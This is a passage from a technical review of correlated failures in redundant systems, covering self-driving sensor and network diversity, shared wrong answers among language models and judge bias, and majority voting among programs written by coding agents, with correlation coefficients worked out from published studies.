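The argument matters because developers have wanted to rely on independence. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) set a target of one accident per billion hours for faults such as sensing mistakes, and claimed that much smaller data sets would be enough because some pairs of sensors have completely uncorrelated errors. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) accepts separate targets for redundant channels only if the developer verifies that the channels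 are independent or includes their dependence in a statistical model, such as the beta-binomial.

### A different sensor or a different network

Cars can also carry different kinds of sensor, usually cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. Gottschalk and colleagues built a simplified version of this arrangement using three-dimensional models of handwritten digits. Each of five networks received a flat image of the same digit from a different angle. The average coefficient was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for the five networks that read identical images of letters. Pooling the five answers gave an accuracy of 89 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for the best single network. For letters, pooling had improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

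The comparison is confounded because the task changed as well as the input, and the networks were much less accurate on the digits. All five networks still failed together on about 3 per cent of digits, compared with the 0.1 per cent expected if their failures were independent. Training them to fail on different inputs brought no further improvement.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compared adding a second camera with adding a second network in a driving simulator. One network with one camera was wrong about 19 per cent of the objects, counting missed objects and false detections. When the same network also used a second camera 30 centimetres to the side, both results were wrong on 15.5 per cent of objects. When a different network was added to the original camera, both were wrong on 9.6 per cent. If the two error rates in each pair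 were equal, these results imply a rho of about 0.75 for the second camera and 0.41 for the second network.

Nagao and Machida tested seven networks, and the same calculation for all 21 pairs gives values from about 0.20 to 0.72. The highest value is for two versions of YOLO, a family of fast object detectors, and the lowest is for two networks with unrelated designs. Architecture made a large difference, unlike in the 2021 experiments, where the alternative architecture had only one extra layer. These coefficients are approximate because the published error rates are averages over images rather than counts of objects.

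A second camera is the same kind of sensor, however. For physically different ones, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only network and a LiDAR-only network on real driving scenes and recorded which of them detected each of 187,544 objects. They report the four counts as percentages, from which rho can be calculated:

| Distance from the car | Camera misses | LiDAR misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent | Rho |
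|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |

The coefficient is lowest near the car, where a missed object is most urgent, but even there both networks miss the same object nearly twice as often as independent networks would. Part of the overall value of 0.40 arises because distant objects are hard for both sensors to detect. Rho also varies by type of object. It is lower for pedestrians (about 0.31) than for trucks (about 0.51), although pedestrians are the more dangerous case, with both networks missing 37 per cent of them compared with 26 per cent of trucks.

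These rates are for single detections at one setting of the networks, so they don't give the probability that a car will fail to detect a pedestrian it is approaching. They exclude false alarms and depend on the two networks chosen. When Cao and colleagues tried weaker camera networks, the proportions changed, but pedestrians were still more likely than cars to be detected only by the camera.

No one has yet proven that a different sensor lowers the coefficient more than a different network does. The camera and LiDAR pair had different networks as well as different sensors, and its overall value of 0.40 is well within the range for different networks on one simulated camera. Results from the toy experiment favour different inputs, while those from the simulator suggest that a second sensor of the same kind helps less than a second network. Settling the question would require testing both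 kinds of pair on the same objects.

Radar might do better, but neither of these driving studies measured it. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, review faults in cameras, LiDAR and radar. They note that radar is largely immune to poor light and works well in bad weather, while fog and rain scatter the light that cameras and LiDAR depend on. They also list calibration errors and timing errors between sensors, which can spoil the combined result even when each sensor works. They give no correlation coefficients, but researchers could measure some with the software they released, which injects 94 kinds of fault into recorded sensor data.

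### Hostile inputs

All these coefficients come from ordinary inputs, so they do not cover attacks. An image altered to fool one classifier often fools others too, which researchers call transfer. The transfer rate is the share of images fooling the first classifier that also fool the second.

A transfer rate is a conditional probability, P(B fails given A fails), for inputs chosen by the attacker. It can't be converted into rho, which is undefined when every image in the test causes A to fail.

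Suppose two classifiers, A and B, each fail on 1 per cent of ordinary images, with rho = 0.2. They fail together on about 0.2 per cent of those images. If an attacker prepares images that fool A, and 30 per cent of them also fool B, the attack defeats the pair on 30 per cent of attempts, about 150 times the rate on ordinary images. The 30 per cent figure is illustrative. Real transfer rates depend on the classifiers, the method of attack and how much the attacker may change the image, so a rate measured for one pair is a poor guide to the rate for another. An attacker with access to both classifiers may exceed the transfer rate by searching for images that fool both at once.

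A different kind of sensor could be more useful against attacks than its coefficient under ordinary conditions indicates, because a printed pattern that confuses a camera network does not by itself change the distances a laser measures. But an attacker may be able to interfere with the laser too, and Cao and colleagues' counts include neither kind of attack.

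## Values measured for language models and the code they write

Two large studies from 2025 measured how often language models make the same mistakes, but neither reported rho. Values of rho for language models come from smaller tests and from experiments in which many models write the same program.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues took their main data from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results. The HuggingFace leaderboard provided answers from 349 open models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm leaderboard provided answers from 71 models, some of them proprietary, to 14,042. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

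When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average. They would have agreed a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42 per cent and the chance rate was 13 per cent. Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5 per cent of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance.

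Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which pairs agreed most. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 8. On Helm, sharing a developer raised agreement by only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. For two models from different developers, the Helm regression predicts 74 per cent agreement if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 52 per cent if both are one standard deviation less accurate.

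Faulty reference answers may explain some of the effect of accuracy, because they account for a larger share of accurate models' failures. When the reference answer is wrong, two good models will both give the true answer, and the test will record the same mistake for each. If two models choose at random among three wrong options whenever they really fail, they will appear to agree on 40 per cent of their shared failures when a tenth of those failures come from faulty reference answers, and on 56 per cent when a third do. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so random choice is a low baseline.

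However, neither explanation fully accounts for how often some pairs agreed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both failed on about 22 per cent of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

In the third data set, 20 models rated how well 60 CVs suited 30 jobs. Kim and colleagues rated a quarter of the combinations themselves and compared the models' deviations from their ratings. For pairs of models from different companies, the average correlation between these deviations was about 0.65. The researchers also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language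 model, about 20 per cent received none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so not every rejection was necessarily a failure.

Neither the 60 per cent nor the 0.65 can go into the formula for joint failure probability. The 60 per cent does not measure how often two models fail together. The 0.65 measures how far numerical ratings deviate in the same direction, and no fixed threshold separates a failing rating from an acceptable one.

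### Capability and AI judges

Goel and colleagues also found that better models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models from the HuggingFace leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then used CAPA, their measure of agreement beyond chance, to compare each model with others in its group from different developers. Average similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they think difficulty is unlikely to explain the trend. A later analysis by Jo and colleagues makes this less certain, because most of the correlation disappeared once the predictions allowed for difficulty. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, so similar training after the first stage may be one cause.

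These similarities matter when one model checks another's work. In a second experiment, nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the reference answers. All nine tended to give higher marks to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51.

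To check whether the judges were simply rewarding accuracy, Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged. The correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The experiment cannot prove that similarity causes the higher marks, but a causal link would be easy to explain, because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer is likely to accept it.

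CAPA values cannot go into the formula either, because CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement even though both models have failed.

### Measurements on newer models

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports values of rho for 15 models that were current in June 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average over all pairs was 0.46 on a mixture of four question sets and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. At 0.38, two models that each fail on 15 per cent of questions fail together on about 7 per cent, compared with 2 per cent if their failures were independent. Adding the second model therefore halves the failure rate at best, and only if the system can tell which model is right.

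Both averages are rough. The mixture included MATH-500, where Chen later found many grading defects, and such defects raise rho. The MMLU-Pro value comes from only 200 questions.

Models can also be confident in a mistake they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with models from Anthropic's Claude family on 46 graduate-level science questions, six of which all four models got wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, average confidence was about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude. The paper describes this comparison as exploratory, and the test for identical wrong answers on one set of only 12 shared failures was not statistically significant. The failures of the 2021 image networks also coincided most when the networks were certain.

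*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a higher figure for forecasting, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The typical figure it gives for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The models' average was 0.78 without the questions whose answers they might have seen in training. Like the CV ratings, these are correlations between the sizes of errors, so they are not values of rho. An unexpected outcome also pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, even when the forecasters work independently.

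### One geometric mistake in many programs

Programs are easier to study than answers to questions, because a researcher can run each one on a million inputs. Knight and Leveson did this in 1986. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, without contact with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every version passed 200 acceptance tests. When the versions were then run on a million random inputs, they failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in the geometry.

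*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* describes a June 2026 repetition of the experiment, with coding agents in place of students. A coding agent is software that lets a language model write, run and correct code. The researchers combined five agents, 23 models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust) into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program. Of these programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on the million inputs.

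On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed together, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. But 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and rho is undefined for any pair that includes one of them. That leaves 210 of the 1,128 pairs with a coefficient, which is exactly 1 for 121 of them.

Almost all the perfect correlations come from one cluster of programs. The published counts are consistent only if 18 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and 16 of those failed on nothing else. Those 16 programs form 120 of the 121 perfectly correlated pairs. The other pair failed together on the ten remaining inputs. The cluster includes programs in all three languages and from several agents.

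The failures were concentrated in two of the specification's 15 conditions, both of which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The main cause was that many of the programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, instead of the correct circle, which is the smallest one that contains them. When the points form a triangle, the two circles are the same unless one angle is obtuse, in which case the circumcircle is larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13, so a program that uses it will wrongly report that they do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

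The mistake caused a failure on about one input in 2,400, so the 200 random acceptance tests would have caught it in only about 8 per cent of the programs that contained it.

A smaller group of failures occurred because the specification is ambiguous about how to compare an angle with a threshold. Programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro used a different method from the reference program. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results once the specification's tolerance for rounding applies. Unlike the circle mistake, which is wrong on any reading of the specification, whether these programs were wrong depends on how one reads it.

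### Getting one number from mostly undefined pairs

The 210 defined values average about 0.64, but they cover only pairs in which both programs have failed, so the average does not describe two programs picked at random from the 48. The average program failed on 387 inputs in a million. If an assessor used 0.64 as rho for a random pair, the formula would give about 248 joint failures in a million inputs.

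The true figure is about 57, the mean number of shared failures across all 1,128 pairs, including pairs with none. This mean corresponds to a rho of about 0.15 for two randomly chosen programs. It is more useful to a developer who has not yet generated the programs, because a new program may be flawless. For a developer who already has two programs and has seen both fail, that pair's own result is more useful.

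The worst program in the study failed on 10,469 inputs, including all 419 of the cluster's. Its coefficient with each of the 16 programs that failed only on those 419 is 0.20, the highest value possible when two programs' failure probabilities differ this much.

### Majority votes among the programs

The researchers also simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, though the worst group failed 419 times. The share that never failed rose from 56 per cent of single programs to 68 per cent of groups.

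Almost every group that failed at all failed exactly 419 times, because it contained at least two of the 18 programs that failed on those inputs. If the failures had been independent, two programs that each fail 419 times in a million would share less than one failure on average.

Much of the fall in the average came from outvoting the worst program. Without that program, the average would have been about 173 failures for a single program and 123 for a group of three. Voting therefore protected well against one very bad program but much less against a mistake that many programs shared.

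These results come from one specification and one program per configuration, so another run could produce a cluster of a different size. The million inputs were random, and a real radar might produce obtuse triangles more or less often than they did.

### Votes on 224 programming problems

Nogueira and colleagues used far more problems but fewer tests for each. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 contest-style problems in five languages, using three kinds of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed a few basic tests and simulated votes among the rest. They counted a vote as correct on a problem only if the majority passed every test.

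Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for votes of three and 0.91 for votes of five. To judge whether this was a good result, Nogueira and colleagues calculated how reliable the same programs would have been if their failures had been independent. They then divided the actual gain by the gain under independence:

share of gain realised = (vote − average program) / (independent vote − average program).

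Votes of three achieved 0.43 of the gain that independent failures would have given, and votes of five achieved 0.44, so using larger votes barely changed the share. This share, which is not a correlation, is 1 when voting works as well as it would with independent failures and 0 when it brings no gain.

Programs' failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. The share of pairs that failed together significantly more often than chance rose from 66 to 72 per cent. The larger number of edge cases explains part of that rise, but the coefficients estimated earlier also rose, from roughly 0.68 to 0.77. These coefficients describe only programs that had failed at least one test, so they are much higher than the coefficient for two programs picked at random would be.

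On the problems where programs failed most alike, the shared fault was usually easy to see. For one problem, 254 programs used a method whose running time grew with the size of the input instead of an available direct formula, and all of them ran out of time on the large tests. Four of the twelve models wrote 209 of these programs, and the strongest models wrote none.

### Reconciling the two studies of code

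The missile study calls voting among coding agents a useful engineering strategy, while Nogueira and colleagues conclude that current models are not independent enough for effective voting. The conclusions differ mostly because the missile study compares the votes with the average single program, whereas Nogueira and colleagues compare them with independent programs and with the best single model.

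Nogueira and colleagues' calculation can also be applied to the missile programs. There, 56 per cent of single programs and 68 per cent of groups of three never failed. If failures had been independent, about 89 per cent of the groups would never have failed, a figure that depends on failure counts worked out from the published totals. Voting therefore achieved about 0.37 of the gain expected under independence. This is a little less than the 0.43 for the contest problems, but the two results agree quite well considering how different the tasks were.

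Redundancy can thus improve reliability on average, even though a shared fault limits how reliable many of the individual systems can be. If two programs in a group of three make the circle mistake, improving the third cannot prevent the resulting failures.

Programs that fail on the 419 inputs form a majority in about 31 per cent of groups of three and 27 per cent of groups of five, so larger groups lower the risk, but slowly. A vote of all 48 programs would get these inputs right, because only 18 fail on them. The fault is therefore milder than the shared cause in the beta-factor model, which makes every component fail. If more than half the programs had contained the fault, adding voters would have made the result worse.

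In both studies, the best single program or model was at least as good as any vote. Of the 48 missile programs, 27 never failed, so no group could improve on them. In the contest study, the most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. Voting can still be useful because a developer may not know in advance which program is best, as all 48 missile programs had passed the same acceptance tests. But a developer should test the best single model thoroughly before paying for several.

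### Which kinds of diversity help

Nogueira and colleagues compared votes among programs that had something in common with votes among programs that differed in that respect. The table gives the share of the possible gain that each kind of vote realised:

| What the programs have in common | Votes of three | Votes of five |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
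| Same kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different models, languages or prompts | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The last row applies to all three comparisons because varying the model, the language or the prompt gave the same figure to two decimal places. Varying the model made the largest difference, and in votes of three, all twelve models did better when combined with other models than with more copies of themselves. The failure correlation coefficient was also higher for two programs from the same model than for two from different models, by roughly 0.12 on ordinary tests and 0.18 on edge cases.

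Programs written under different prompts failed together about as often as programs written under the same prompt. The differences between the three prompts were not trivial, since one asked for step-by-step reasoning and another asked for an unconventional solution. If reviewing resembles programming in this respect, running three reviewers on one model with differently worded instructions therefore provides only weak redundancy.

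The evidence is mixed on whether using different programming languages reduces shared failures. It helped somewhat with the contest problems, especially when one of the two languages was Python. Among the missile programs, 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs with a coefficient failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the language can remove faults that come from the language itself, such as an integer that overflows in C but not in Python, but it doesn't prevent mistakes in geometry, which a model can make in any language.

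Using different agents did not break up the cluster either. Among pairs with a coefficient, rho was 1 for 65 per cent of those from the same agent and 55 per cent of those from different agents. But none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input. The choice of agent may therefore matter a good deal, though with 11 programs on one task it is hard to separate the agent's effect from that of the models it ran.

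Buying models from different companies is the most common way to seek diversity, but the evidence that it helps is weaker than the evidence for using different models in general. In Chen's data, the average rho on MMLU-Pro was 0.40 for models from the same family and 0.38 for models from different families. For two models that each fail on 15 per cent of questions, that difference lowers the joint failure probability only from 7.4 to 7.1 per cent. The difference in rho was larger on the mixture of question sets (0.53 against 0.46). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when language models judged other models' answers, judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider.

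These results are consistent with the contest study because "same model" and "same company" are different comparisons. Programs from one model come from repeated runs of identical weights, while models from one company may differ in size, age and training. Using different models instead of copies of one seems to provide most of the benefit, and choosing models from different companies adds less.

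A developer can also compare what the models write. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* does this with a file compressor, which saves space by finding repeated patterns. If two answers have patterns in common, compressing them together takes less space than compressing them separately. The distance between two answers is

(size of both compressed together − smaller separate size) / larger separate size.

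If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 800 bytes together, the distance between them is (800 − 400) / 500 = 0.8. The researchers calculated this distance for 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. They then shuffled the bytes of each answer and repeated the calculation, so that they could subtract the part of the distance that comes only from how often each character appears.

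They compared these distances with the models' shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Their measure of shared errors corrects for wrong options that attract many models by using the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different pairs averaged 0.086, which is still above chance. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict shared errors on their own, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two extremes.

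The method needs no answer key, so it is an easy way to shortlist models, but it cannot replace testing them on the task itself. After controlling for accuracy and differences in meaning, the researchers found a correlation of only −0.22 between distance and shared errors. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly different from zero on just four.

Testing is worthwhile because pairs of models differ so much. In the contest study, voting among five programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini-2.0-flash, the least correlated pair, achieved 0.69 of the possible gain. Voting among five programs from Ministral-3 and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder was less reliable than the average program in the vote, although these two models also come from different companies.
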